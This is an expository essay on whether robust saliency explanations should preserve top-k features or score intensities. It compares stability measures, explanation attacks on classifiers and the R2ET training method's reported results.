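# Whether a robust explanation should preserve its top-k features or its saliency intensities

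## Saliency scores and the ways to measure their stability

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, to one of several classes. Many classifiers are neural networks, which depend on so many learned numbers that nobody can tell from those numbers why an input was assigned to a particular class. Saliency methods are one way to explain these predictions. They give each feature of the input (a pixel, say, or an applicant's income) a saliency score, which is a number representing its part in the prediction. The scores for one input make up a saliency map, which software often draws as a heatmap. A doctor might use the map to see which region of a scan led a classifier to call a tumour malignant.

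An imperceptible change to the input can leave the prediction the same but produce a very different saliency map. Researchers therefore try to make explanations robust, meaning that the explanation should change little when the input changes slightly and the prediction does not. They disagree about whether the few highest-scoring features should stay the same or the scores should keep their sizes. This disagreement is partly hidden in the choice of measure, because the same pair of maps can look stable by one measure and very unstable by another.

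### The gradient map and the attack on it

The simplest saliency map is a gradient. Write $f_c(x)$ for the probability that a classifier gives to class $c$ on an input $x$ with $n$ features. The map for the predicted class is

$$I(x) = \nabla_x f_c(x),$$

and its $i$-th entry, $I_i(x)$, is the rate at which the probability changes when feature $i$ rises a little and everything else stays put. Papers vary the recipe. Some take the gradient of the logit, the raw class score that the network computes before it converts scores to probabilities. Many drop the minus signs, and some divide each entry by the sum of all entries so that the map adds up to one.

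An explanation attack is a search for the small input change that does the most damage to the map. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, write it as

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le \epsilon, \quad \arg\max_c f_c(x+\delta) = \arg\max_c f_c(x).$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the input, and $\epsilon$ is the limit on its size, which keeps the change too small to notice. The last condition keeps the predicted class the same. $D$ is a distance between two maps. The formula doesn't specify which distance to use, and that choice determines what counts as damage.

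Requiring two inputs to share a predicted class is a weaker condition than it looks, because the classifier can be nearly certain about one and almost undecided about the other. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Robustness* that the model's outputs for such inputs are not really similar, so a difference between their saliency maps may not reflect a flaw in the saliency method. They count $\tilde{x}$ as similar to $x$ only if the two inputs are close together and their logits for the predicted class differ by no more than a set amount. This changes which pairs of inputs a test should compare, but they still compare the maps with an ordinary ℓ2 distance, so the question about $D$ remains.

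### Where the problem came from

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou introduced the attack in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017, published at AAAI in 2019) and tested it on three saliency methods. The first was the plain gradient. The second, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along a path from a neutral reference input to the actual input and multiplies the total by the difference between the two inputs. The third, DeepLIFT, works backwards through the network layer by layer and shares out the class score according to how far each neuron's activation is from its value on a reference input. They divided every map by its sum because they wanted attacks that changed the relative values of the scores, not just their overall level.

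As a baseline they moved every pixel up or down at random by the full budget. Their deliberate attacks took up to 300 small steps, each in the direction that most increased a chosen $D$, and kept the most damaging image that still had its original label. For the top-k attack, they noted which $k$ features scored highest on the original image and then pushed down those features' combined share of the saliency:

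$$D = -\sum_{i \in B} R_i(x'),$$

where $B$ is the original top-k set, $x'$ the altered image and $R$ the map after division by its sum. This is a detour. What they wanted to reduce was the number of features that stay in the top-k set, but a count moves in jumps and gives a step-by-step search no slope to follow. The mass-center attack treats saliency as weight spread over the picture and drives its centre of gravity as far as possible from where it began. The final version of the paper adds a targeted attack, which moves saliency to a region of the attacker's choosing. In one example the network still classified a photograph as a trailer truck, but the focus of the map had moved to a cloud above the truck.

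They ran the main comparison on 512 images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, that a small network called SqueezeNet had classified correctly. For all three saliency methods, random changes with a budget of 8 per pixel value left, on average, less than 30% of the 1,000 most salient pixels in the top 1,000. Deliberate attacks disrupted the maps far more at the same budget and altered them significantly even at a budget of 2. Integrated gradients was the most robust of the three methods. The maps were more robust on the smaller images of CIFAR-10, which fits their view that fragility grows with the number of input features.

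Those figures describe networks from nearly ten years ago, but later work has confirmed the weakness and found ways to reduce it. In *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, Wang and Kong (2024) attacked a network with standard training and found a top-k overlap of 0.34 for gradient maps and 0.47 for integrated gradients. The overlap was about 0.84 for both types of map in a network trained with an earlier method designed to make maps stable.

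A finding by Ghorbani and colleagues, in the first paper on the problem, bears directly on the choice of $D$. The top-k and mass-center attacks were about equally strong by top-1000 overlap and by rank correlation, but the mass-center attack changed the look of the heatmap more. The distance that the centre of gravity moved matched this perceived change better than either of the other two measures. Random noise showed the opposite mismatch. It pushed most of the top 1,000 pixels out of the set, yet only local pockets of saliency shifted and the overall shape of the heatmap hardly changed. The paper reports no experiment with viewers, so these observations rest only on careful inspection by three researchers.

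Their explanation for the fragility is short. To a first approximation, a small change $\delta$ in the input changes the map by

$$I(x+\delta) - I(x) \approx H\delta,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the class score. A linear model has no second derivatives, so its gradient map is the same everywhere and no attack can touch it. Ghorbani and colleagues then take the next simplest case, a weighted sum of the features passed through one curved function, $S = g(w^\top x)$. Each saliency score changes there by the same relative amount,

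$$\frac{w^\top \delta \; g''(w^\top x)}{g'(w^\top x)},$$

and an attacker who sets $\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ can make this large when there are many features, because the small contributions all add up. They offer this as the simplest model open to attack. But a factor common to all features cannot alter their order, and once the map is divided by its sum, nothing in it has changed at all. Whether this model is fragile depends on whether a doubling of every score counts as a change. A network whose features respond differently from one another is needed before the order can move.

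As the same paper points out, a gradient map correctly shows the network's sensitivity at one exact input, both before and after the attack. The two maps differ because the network behaves differently on two inputs that look the same to a person, so the difference does not mean that the saliency methods are broken.

### What the measures register and what they ignore

Let $a$ be the list of scores before the input changes and $b$ the list after it, with $n$ features in each.

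**Top-k overlap**, which many papers call top-k intersection or precision@k, is the share of the original top-k set that survives:

$$\text{P@}k(a,b) = \frac{|a_{[k]} \cap b_{[k]}|}{k},$$

where $a_{[k]}$ is the set of the $k$ highest-scoring features in $a$. It ignores the order within the set and the sizes of all the scores. Nor does it register how far a feature has fallen: one that slips from place $k$ to place $k+1$ costs as much as one that drops to the bottom.

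**Spearman's correlation** replaces each score with its rank and then computes the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks. If no scores tie, this comes to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

with $d_i$ the difference between feature $i$'s two ranks. **Kendall's correlation** works on pairs of features instead. In the notation of Wang and Kong (2022), in *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity*, it is

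$$\tau = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \mathrm{sign}(a_i - a_j)\,\mathrm{sign}(b_i - b_j).$$

In tau-a, a pair adds one to the sum if both lists put it in the same order, subtracts one if they put it in opposite orders, and adds nothing if either list ties them. Both correlations run from −1 to 1 and discard the sizes of the scores. They also weight all parts of the ranking equally, so a swap at places 1 and 2 lowers either correlation by the same amount as a swap at places 901 and 902.

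This last property matters a great deal for long lists. Suppose the first ten of 1,000 features swap places, as a block, with the second ten. The top-10 overlap falls to zero, but Kendall's correlation is 0.9996 because only 100 of the 499,500 pairs have reversed. If the first ten instead stay where they were and the other 990 reverse their order, the top-10 overlap is 100% and Kendall's correlation is −0.96. Real attacks rarely produce changes this extreme, but the examples show that neither measure can substitute for the other.

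**ℓp distance** leaves ranks behind and adds up the changes in the scores:

$$\|a-b\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |a_i - b_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

With $p=1$, the $\ell_p$ distance is the sum of the absolute changes in the scores. With $p=2$, it is straight-line distance, which gives more weight to a few large changes than to many small ones. A drop of 0.5 in the leading feature counts the same as a drop of 0.5 in a minor one, which Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023) criticize in *Robust Ranking Explanations*. The distance also depends on overall scale, so it is large if every score doubles, even though the features' relative scores are unchanged.

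**Cosine similarity** removes the dependence on scale. It is

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\|a\|_2\,\|b\|_2},$$

which equals 1 whenever one list is a positive multiple of the other. It still responds to the relative sizes of the scores, and the large scores dominate it. If one first stretches or shrinks both lists to length one, the squared ℓ2 distance between them is exactly $2 - 2\cos(a,b)$, so cosine similarity is in effect ℓ2 distance with the scale taken out.

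None of these five measures uses the position of a feature in the input, so shuffling the pixels of both heatmaps in the same way would leave all five values unchanged. The centre-of-gravity measure does use position, which may be why it matched perceived change better.

Kiourti and colleagues list ℓ1 and ℓ2 distance, top-k overlap and both rank correlations as current ways to compare maps. Among the training methods that defend against attacks, Wang and Kong (2024) list two that minimise an ℓp distance and one that uses Pearson's correlation (cosine similarity after subtracting each list's average). Their own earlier method uses cosine similarity because they think a map's direction matters but its magnitude does not. Researchers may therefore train a network with one measure and report the result with another.

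Training needs a measure that changes smoothly, and Kendall's correlation does not because it depends on ranks. A theorem in Wang and Kong's 2022 paper supports using cosine similarity as a substitute. Let $X'$ be a list made from a list $X$ by swapping two of its entries or shrinking one. Averaged over all lists $Y$ that are closer to $X$ than to $X'$ in cosine similarity, Kendall's correlation with $X$ is at least as high as with $X'$. The result is about an average, so it may not hold for a particular pair of maps.

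The choice of measure also affects how large an improvement appears. In the 2024 paper's tests on the network with standard training, averaging integrated gradients maps over random nearby inputs raised their top-k overlap only from 0.47 to 0.53, but more than doubled their Kendall's correlation, from 0.17 to 0.38.

### Six features and two changed maps

Chen and colleagues use an example that can be checked by hand to argue that a small ℓ2 distance does not guarantee the same top features. This is part of their case for R2ET, a training method that protects the top-k set. The features are the kind of information a lender might hold on an applicant. The first row gives the original saliency scores, and versions A and B are the maps for two slightly altered inputs.

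| | Savings | Income | Education | Spouse | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Version A | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Version B | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

In version A, Savings has fallen by 0.5 and now ranks below Income, while Spouse, Education and Age have fallen slightly. In version B, Savings is unchanged, Income has fallen from 0.8 to 0.3, and Spouse has risen from 0.4 to 0.7, the same score as Education.

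The squared changes in A are 0.25, 0.01, 0.09 and 0.01, so the ℓ2 distance is the square root of 0.36, or 0.60. In B they are 0.25 and 0.09, so the distance is the square root of 0.34, or about 0.58. The other measures are calculated from their formulas in the same way.

| Measure | Version A | Version B | Closer to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 distance | 0.60 | 0.58 | B, narrowly |
| ℓ1 distance | 1.0 | 0.8 | B |
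| Top-3 overlap | 100% | 67% | A |
| Top-1 overlap | 0% | 100% | B |
| Cosine similarity | 0.96 | 0.94 | A |
| Spearman's correlation | 0.88 | 0.81 | A |
| Kendall's tau-a | 0.67 | 0.67 | neither |
| ℓ2 distance after dividing by the sum | 0.15 | 0.18 | A |

Chen and colleagues draw attention to the contrast between ℓ2 distance and top-3 overlap, which these two versions show. Version B is closer to the original in ℓ2 distance, but Spouse has replaced Income in its top three. Top-k overlap also depends on the choice of k. With $k=1$, B does better because its top feature is still Savings, while A's is now Income. Kendall's correlation is the same for both versions because, in each, the pairs that kept their order outnumber those that reversed by ten, out of fifteen. However, tau-b, a common variant that adjusts for tied pairs, gives A a higher score, 0.75 to B's 0.69.

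The figure is also weaker evidence against ℓ2 distance than it appears, because B is closer to the original than A by only 0.02. An earlier version of the figure, in *Robust Ranking Explanations*, gave distances of 2.4 and 1.1, a far wider gap than the one calculated from the scores printed in 2024. B's narrow advantage comes from overall scale. The original scores add up to 3.4, A's to only 2.4 and B's to 3.2, so part of A's distance is due to a general fading of the map. Dividing each list by its sum, as Ghorbani and colleagues did with every map in their experiments, reduces A's ℓ2 distance to 0.15, compared with 0.18 for B, and ℓ2 distance then agrees with top-3 overlap. A defender of intensities could reply that the example shows only that maps should be normalised first.

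That reply does not cover every ℓp distance. B remains closer by ℓ1 distance after the same division, at 0.28 against 0.31, because ℓ1 distance gives less weight to B's single large loss in Income. The second example, a pair of altered images, has a wider margin. The image with the smaller ℓ2 distance (0.07 against 0.10 in the 2023 version) kept 36% of its top 50 pixels, while the other kept 92%. Distance and overlap can therefore conflict, though the six-feature case demonstrates this only weakly.

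The choice between A and B depends on what the reader takes from the map and does with it, so further calculation will not settle it. Suppose the applicant had asked the lender why the classifier refused the loan. With map A, she would hear the same three reasons as before, but Income would come first and Savings would matter much less. With map B, the main reason would keep its place and its full strength, but Income would almost vanish and her spouse would become as important as her education. The measures score these changes differently because they were designed to detect different things.

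## The case for keeping the top-k features stable

Chen and colleagues would choose map A, because it leaves the applicant with the same three reasons as before. They argue that people can attend to only a few items at once, so explanation software usually shows only the highest-scoring features. Changes in the remaining scores cannot mislead a reader who never sees them, but a different feature in the top few can. An ℓp distance does not distinguish between these changes because, as Chen and colleagues write in the 2023 version, it "considers the importance of all features equally". A developer who trains a network to keep that distance small may therefore get very stable minor scores and still lose a top feature to an attack.

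Small changes to many minor features can add as much to the ℓ2 distance between two explanations as a noticeable change to one top feature. An image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. Suppose a reader sees only the top 50. If the scores of the other 734 pixels each change by 0.01, their squared changes add up to about 0.073, the same as if the score of a single top pixel had changed by 0.27. The reader could notice only the change to the top pixel.

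Chen and colleagues cite a 2003 article on the "magic number seven" and a paper on recommender systems to support their claims about readers, but their own experiments have no human participants. Whether people see only the top features also depends on the display. A refusal letter that lists three reasons shows only those three, but a heatmap colours every pixel, so the argument there has to assume that viewers attend only to the top features.

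Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, put more weight on an inconsistency in research practice. Many researchers already used top-k overlap to report how robust their explanations were, but most designed their attacks and defences around ℓp distances. This criticism is fair, and it doesn't depend on psychology. But researchers could also remove the inconsistency by reporting ℓp distances. Preferring top-k overlap still requires the claim about readers, and the 2022 version simply assumes that top-k overlap represents human perception.

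### From gaps to thickness

Top-k overlap moves in jumps, so Chen and colleagues could not train a network on it directly. They work instead with the gap between two features' scores,

$$h(x,i,j) = I_i(x) - I_j(x).$$

They number the features from the highest score to the lowest on the original input, so the gap is positive whenever $i$ comes before $j$. An attacker reverses the order of the two features by finding a nearby input $x'$ at which the gap is negative.

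A gap at one input reveals little about what happens nearby, so they average it over a neighbourhood. The result is the pairwise ranking thickness:

$$\Theta(f,x,\mathcal{D},i,j) = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\int_0^1 h(x(t),i,j)\,dt\right], \qquad x(t) = (1-t)x + tx'.$$

To compute it, one picks a nearby input $x'$ from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, averages the gap along the straight line from $x$ to $x'$, and then averages the results over different choices of $x'$. The nearby inputs can come from random noise or from an attack.

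In the lender's example, Income leads Spouse by 0.4 in the original map and trails it by 0.4 in version B. If both scores change steadily between the two inputs, the positive and negative parts cancel and the average gap is zero. The 2022 and 2023 versions of the paper started from a different definition, the share of the path on which the original order holds, which would be one half here. That share is easier to interpret, but it counts yes-or-no outcomes and is hard to train on for the same reason as top-k overlap, so Chen and colleagues replaced it with the average gap.

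The top-k thickness averages over every pair that has one feature inside the top-k set and one outside it:

$$\Theta(f,x,\mathcal{D},k) = \frac{1}{k(n-k)} \sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{j=k+1}^{n} \Theta(f,x,\mathcal{D},i,j).$$

For an MNIST image with $k=50$, protecting the top-k set involves 36,700 pairs of features, compared with 306,936 for protecting the whole ranking. Swapping the scores of two top features, or of two minor ones, doesn't affect the total. Chen and colleagues mention variants that would account for order, such as averaging the thickness over every $k$ up to some limit, but leave them for later work.

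At a single input, this average is the mean score of the top-k features minus the mean score of the rest. It is 0.67 (0.90 − 0.23) in the lender's original map, 0.60 in version A and 0.40 in version B, so A ranks above B, as it did on top-3 overlap. Spouse has already displaced Income in B, but the average is still well above zero because wide gaps between other pairs make up for the swapped pair.

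### How R2ET trains a network

R2ET stands for Robust Ranking Explanation via Thickness. The obvious way to train for thickness would be to add it directly to the training objective, but this is slow. Each training example would need many nearby inputs, many points on each path and two backward passes per point. (A backward pass is the computation that produces a network's gradients.) Chen and colleagues therefore use a lower bound that depends only on the original input:

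$$\Theta(f,x,\mathcal{D},i,j) \;\ge\; h(x,i,j) - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\,\|H_i(x) - H_j(x)\|_2.$$

Here $H_i(x)$ is the part of the Hessian that describes how quickly feature $i$'s score changes with the input, and $\epsilon$ again limits the size of the input change. The bound is the gap between the two scores at the original input, minus an allowance for how far they could move towards each other within that limit. The derivation assumes that the scores change linearly with the input, so the bound is reliable only for small changes.

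There are two ways to raise the bound: widen the gaps or make the scores change more slowly. R2ET does both. It searches for the network weights $w$ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathcal{L}_{cls} - \lambda_1 \sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{j=k+1}^{n} h(x,i,j) + \lambda_2 \|H(x)\|_2\right].$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss, which is large when the network makes mistakes. The second rewards wide gaps between the top-k features and the others. The third penalizes the size of the Hessian, which training software can estimate by comparing the gradients at two nearby inputs. The developer sets the terms' relative weights through $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. Together, the two extra terms require two additional backward passes.

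Chen and colleagues present this as a substitute for adversarial training that needs less computation. In adversarial training, developers attack each training example and then train the network on the result, and some earlier methods took 40 search steps per example. Chen and colleagues also worry about an arms race, since a network that resists the attacks used in training may fail against a stronger one. They prove that their loss is equivalent to a form of adversarial training in which the attacker picks a separate input change for each pair of features, within a shared budget. This attacker differs somewhat from a real one, who must choose a single change for all the pairs.

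If $\lambda_1$ is zero, only the Hessian penalty remains, and R2ET becomes a defence that Dombrowski and colleagues published in 2021, which came out of work on ℓp distances. If $\lambda_2$ is zero, training only widens the gaps. These two special cases can be used to check how much the concern with ranking adds to the older approach.

Another variant, R2ET-mm, compares only the lowest-scoring features in the top-k set with the highest-scoring features outside it, because a feature near the bottom of the ranking is unlikely to reach the top k. In the lender's example with $k=3$, the most important comparison would be between Education, at 0.7, and Spouse, at 0.4.

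None of these methods has access to a correct ranking. At each training step, R2ET is designed to preserve the network's ranking from the previous step.

### The tests

The 2024 proceedings paper covers eight datasets. Three are tables: Adult (census records, 28 features), Bank (a telemarketing campaign, 18 features) and COMPAS (criminal defendants, 16 features). Three are image collections: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ROCT, a set of retinal scans. The last two, ADHD and BP, consist of brain networks. Each feature is a connection between two brain regions, with 6,555 features in ADHD and 3,240 in BP. On MNIST and the brain networks, the classifier decides whether two inputs belong to the same class. The explanations are gradient maps except on ROCT, where Chen and colleagues ranked 512 neurons near the end of the network by how strongly they were activated.

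The paper uses $k=8$ for the tabular datasets. It labels the results for all the other datasets $k=50$, although its list of settings gives $k=100$ for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

They attacked every network in two ways. The ranking attack looked for the input change that minimized the summed gaps, and the squared-error attack looked for the one that moved the map furthest in ℓ2 distance. Each attack took up to 1,000 small steps on the tabular data and up to 100 on the other data. They scored both by top-k overlap, which favors the ranking attack because it targets the top-k set directly.

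The ranking attack did more damage than the squared-error attack to the undefended networks on all eight datasets. The difference was largest for ADHD, where the ranking attack left 45.5% of the top 50 features in place and the squared-error attack left 81.1%. On Adult the two attacks were practically equal, at 87.6% and 87.7%. The ADHD result is the most convincing evidence for the mismatch argument, because a researcher who tested that classifier only with a squared-error attack would have greatly overestimated the stability of its top features.

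Chen and colleagues go further and state that more than half of the models kept at least 90% of their top features under the squared-error attack. Their results do not support this if each combination of training method and dataset counts as a model, because only 31 of the 78 reach that level. The pattern also reverses on ROCT, where the squared-error attack removed more top neurons than the ranking attack did for eight of the nine networks. Full R2ET kept 79.3% under the ranking attack but only 70.9% under the squared-error attack, less than the 77.7% that the undefended network kept. An attack built on ℓ2 distance can therefore threaten a top-k set more than a ranking attack does, even in a network trained to protect that set.

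### Where R2ET does better and where it does not

The table gives the percentage of top-k features that remained in the top k after the ranking attack. Softplus smooths a network by replacing the sharp corners in its activation functions with curves.

| Dataset | No defence | Softplus | Hessian penalty only | Gaps only | R2ET | R2ET-mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 87.6 | 97.4 | 87.1 | 97.5 | 92.1 | 87.8 |
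| Bank | 83.0 | 95.4 | 78.4 | 100.0 | 80.4 | 75.1 |
| COMPAS | 84.2 | 99.5 | 82.6 | 91.0 | 92.0 | 82.1 |
| MNIST | 59.0 | 62.9 | 85.2 | 82.8 | 85.7 | 85.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 66.5 | 67.2 | 77.1 | 67.3 | 75.0 | 78.0 |
| ROCT | 71.9 | 73.9 | 78.9 | 79.4 | 79.3 | 79.1 |
| ADHD | 45.5 | 42.5 | 58.2 | 60.7 | 71.6 | 58.8 |
| BP | 69.4 | 68.7 | 75.0 | 70.9 | 71.5 | 73.8 |

Some version of R2ET has the highest figure on six of the eight datasets. The exceptions are COMPAS, where Softplus leads, and BP, where the Hessian penalty alone does. Chen and colleagues put that BP result in brackets because the network was a worse classifier. Excluding it, they found that R2ET's best version had a statistically significant lead on Bank, CIFAR-10, ADHD and BP, as did Softplus on COMPAS. On Adult, MNIST and ROCT, R2ET's best version led the next-best method by half a percentage point or less.

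No version is best throughout. Full R2ET did worse than no defence on Bank, as did R2ET-mm on both Bank and COMPAS. Chen and colleagues suggest using only the gap term when there are few features and adding the Hessian penalty when there are many. They argue that the Hessian penalty tends to shrink the gaps as well as slow the changes. A few features are easy to spread apart without it, they say, but with thousands this is much harder, so slowing the changes becomes worthwhile. The advice fits most of the table, but they arrived at it after seeing these results.

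The comparison with the older defence weakens the claim that training based on ℓp distance protects the wrong thing. On the three image datasets, the Hessian penalty alone came within one point of the best R2ET version. On MNIST it raised the overlap from 59.0% to 85.2%, and adding the gap term raised it by only another half a point. Chen and colleagues write that minimising such terms alone may contribute only marginally to stable rankings, which is hard to reconcile with that result. The three tabular datasets support their claim better, since the Hessian penalty reduced the overlap on all of them and the gap term increased it. Yet Softplus, which is also a smoothing method that doesn't take ranking into account, did very well on the tabular data too.

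The ranking approach seems to add most on ADHD, where full R2ET kept 71.6% of the top features and the best other method, adversarial training, kept 59.4%. R2ET may have achieved part of this gain by sacrificing accuracy. The 2022 version, which has the same overlap figures, also lists each network's AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 for a classifier that guesses). On ADHD, the AUC was 0.77 without a defence and 0.72 with full R2ET, a loss of about 6%. R2ET-mm almost matched the undefended network, at 0.76, but kept only 58.8% of the top features. The Hessian penalty's result on BP is in brackets because of an AUC loss of about 4%, so a consistent rule would also bracket R2ET's best result on ADHD. The loss was smaller on MNIST, where Chen and colleagues report that R2ET's best versions gained 20 to 40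 percentage points of overlap and lost less than 2% of AUC.

The comparison also covered a limited range of methods. Chen and colleagues used a fast version of adversarial training, with a one-step search, so that all the methods would need similar training time. It performed erratically, and on Adult it reduced the overlap from 87.6% to 68.4%. They did not test the slower adversarial methods designed for explanations, including Wang and Kong's, which uses cosine similarity. The results therefore do not show whether training on the ranking is better than training on the direction of the whole map.

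Chen and colleagues also tested whether R2ET's protection extends to other saliency methods. They trained the networks with gradient maps, then attacked explanations from integrated gradients and from SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over many noisy copies of the input. On MNIST, full R2ET kept 88.5% of the top features with SmoothGrad and 90.4% with integrated gradients, compared with 67.9% and 82.8% for the undefended network. It also kept more than the undefended network on both brain datasets. On Adult with integrated gradients, however, the undefended network kept 71.8%, while the four versions of R2ET kept between 54.0% and 57.3%. The paper's statement that R2ET and its variants consistently come first, whatever the explanation method, is therefore too strong.

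### Does thickness predict how hard a map is to attack?

If thickness works as Chen and colleagues intend, an attacker should need more steps to disturb a map with greater thickness. They tested this on individual inputs by counting the steps until a top feature first changed places with one outside the top k. For R2ET's network on COMPAS, the correlation between thickness and the number of steps was 0.89. The correlation for the size of the Hessian was only 0.06, which supports their view that slow-changing scores are not enough to keep the top features stable if the gaps between scores are small.

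They repeated the test with several networks and datasets. The correlation with thickness ranged from 0.50 to 0.94 and was higher than the correlation with the Hessian in every case. On MNIST and the brain networks, almost every attack swapped a pair of features at the first step, so they instead counted the steps until fewer than 80% of the top features remained. Even the networks trained with R2ET therefore did not keep their top-k sets fully intact on those datasets.

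The same attack influenced both quantities in these correlations, because Chen and colleagues calculated thickness from the attacked inputs. When they calculated it from random noise, which is a more independent test, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.31 on COMPAS and from 0.50 to 0.11 on BP, where the Hessian's correlation was 0.13. Thickness measured with noise was still informative on Adult, with a correlation of 0.76 for R2ET's network. But a developer who wants to know in advance which maps are vulnerable would get much less help from thickness than the main results suggest.

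In averages over whole datasets, as in the main results, the network that kept the most top features also had the greatest thickness. Chen and colleagues use this to explain why R2ET sometimes underperforms. Its loss function contains a stand-in for thickness, and improving the stand-in does not always increase thickness. On Bank, full R2ET had an average thickness of 0.934, lower than the undefended network's 0.969, even though R2ET is designed to increase thickness.

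It isn't entirely clear which definition of thickness these averages use. None of them exceeds 1, and the average is exactly 1.0000 for the Bank network that kept all its top features under attack. This pattern would be natural if thickness is the share of the path on which the order holds, but a strange coincidence if it is an average gap. If the averages are shares, they measure how often the ranking survived and give little information about how wide the gaps were.

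The theoretical support for wide gaps is also limited. Chen and colleagues derive a maximum number of steps that an attacker's search can take before it stops making progress. This maximum grows with the range of values that the gaps can take, which they interpret as a reason to widen the gaps. But a higher maximum does not guarantee that the attacker will need many steps to succeed.

### Faithfulness and the changed model

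A map can be stable and still explain the network poorly, for example if it always highlights the same irrelevant features. Chen and colleagues therefore ran three tests of faithfulness in the 2023 version. They removed the highest-scoring features one after another and recorded what fraction had to be removed before the predicted class changed. They also measured how much the predicted probability changed when they removed the top features and when they kept only those features. If the map is faithful, the fraction should be small, the first change in probability should be large, and the second should be small.

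On MNIST, the fraction needed to change the class was 0.37 for the undefended network and 0.18 for R2ET. Removing the top features changed the probability by 0.16 for the undefended network and 0.26 for R2ET, and keeping only those features changed it by 0.23 for both. R2ET's map was therefore better on two of the tests and equal on the third. The results for the tabular data were less consistent. On COMPAS, R2ET did worse on two tests, as the fraction rose from 0.17 without a defence to 0.27, and keeping only the top features changed the probability more. It did better on the third, where removing those features had a slightly larger effect. Chen and colleagues conclude that R2ET's explanations are at least as faithful as the others, which is a reasonable summary of the results as a whole, though not of every dataset.

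These tests compare different networks as well as different maps, so a better score can reflect a difference in the classifier even if its map is no more accurate. On Adult, the network with adversarial training had the best result when only the top features remained (a change of 0.08) and the worst when they were removed (a change of 0.14). We would expect this pattern from a classifier whose probabilities hardly respond to any change in the features.

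The same difficulty affects any judgement of R2ET, because it is a training method and does not change how the saliency map is computed. Chen and colleagues therefore advise against comparing it with SmoothGrad, which computes the map differently for an unchanged network. A fair comparison uses two networks with the same kind of map. Even then, the overlap shows only that each network's explanation resembles its own explanation before the attack. The two networks may rely on different features from the start, since R2ET protects whatever ranking emerges during training.

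Chen and colleagues also retrained finished networks for up to ten rounds, stopping early if the top features began to differ substantially from the original ones or if accuracy dropped a lot. With the gap term alone, the retrained networks kept 100% of their top features under attack on Adult and Bank, and 97.8% on COMPAS. With full R2ET, they kept 85.1% on COMPAS, compared with 92.0% for networks trained with it from scratch. Retraining would suit a lender who wants to keep the present reasons for its decisions, but it would still produce a new classifier, so the lender would have to check whether that classifier also refused the applicant's loan.

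## The case for keeping the intensities stable

A lender that keeps only the top-k set stable could still give an applicant two very different explanations for the same refusal. Suppose Savings, Income and Education have scores of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and a slight change to her application turns these into 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. Savings leads both lists and the other two features tie, so Spearman's correlation is 1 and the top feature has not changed. The applicant would conclude from the first list that her savings decided the matter, but from the second that all three features counted about equally, so saving more might not be enough. Measures that use the sizes of the scores do detect the change, with an ℓ2 distance of 0.69 and a cosine similarity of only 0.65.

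A ranking can also hide a change of sign. With integrated gradients and some other methods, a negative score means that the feature counted against the predicted class. Suppose Savings scores 0.8, Income 0.5 and Education 0.1, and Income then changes to −0.5. Finding the most influential features on either side requires ranking them by absolute value, and that ranking stays the same even though Income has changed from a reason for the refusal to a reason against it. The problem comes more from dropping the minus signs than from ranking, since a ranking of the signed scores would put Income last, while the ℓ2 distance between the two lists of absolute values would be zero.

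If every score falls to a hundredth of its former size, top-k overlap, both rank correlations and cosine similarity all stay perfect. Only a distance between the unnormalised scores would show the change. People who want stable intensities therefore have to decide whether to preserve the proportions between the scores, for which cosine similarity is enough, or the actual sizes, which are worth preserving only if they mean something to the reader.

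### Scores that add up to a prediction

Some saliency methods give scores in the units of the model's output. Integrated gradients is the best-known example among methods for neural networks. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, defined it for an input $x$ and a neutral reference input $\bar{x}$, or baseline, as

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\bar{x} + t(x-\bar{x}))}{\partial x_i}\,dt,$$

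where $F$ is the model's output. The scores satisfy a property called completeness:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(\bar{x}).$$

Integrated gradients moves from the baseline to the actual input in many tiny steps. At each step, the output changes by the sum of each feature's gradient times the change in that feature. The method credits each feature with its own part of that sum, so the credits add up to the whole change in output.

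The simplest case with two interacting features is $F = x_1x_2$. Going from a baseline of (0, 0) to the input (1, 0.8) raises the output from 0 to 0.8, and integrated gradients gives each feature a score of 0.4.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, has a similar property. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. Here the players are the features, and each one receives its average effect on the prediction over all the orders in which one could add them. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) calls the property local accuracy. For a model with two features, *mSHAP* (2021) writes it as

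$$\hat{y} = \mu + s_1 + s_2,$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the prediction, $\mu$ is the average prediction over the training data, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the features' SHAP values.

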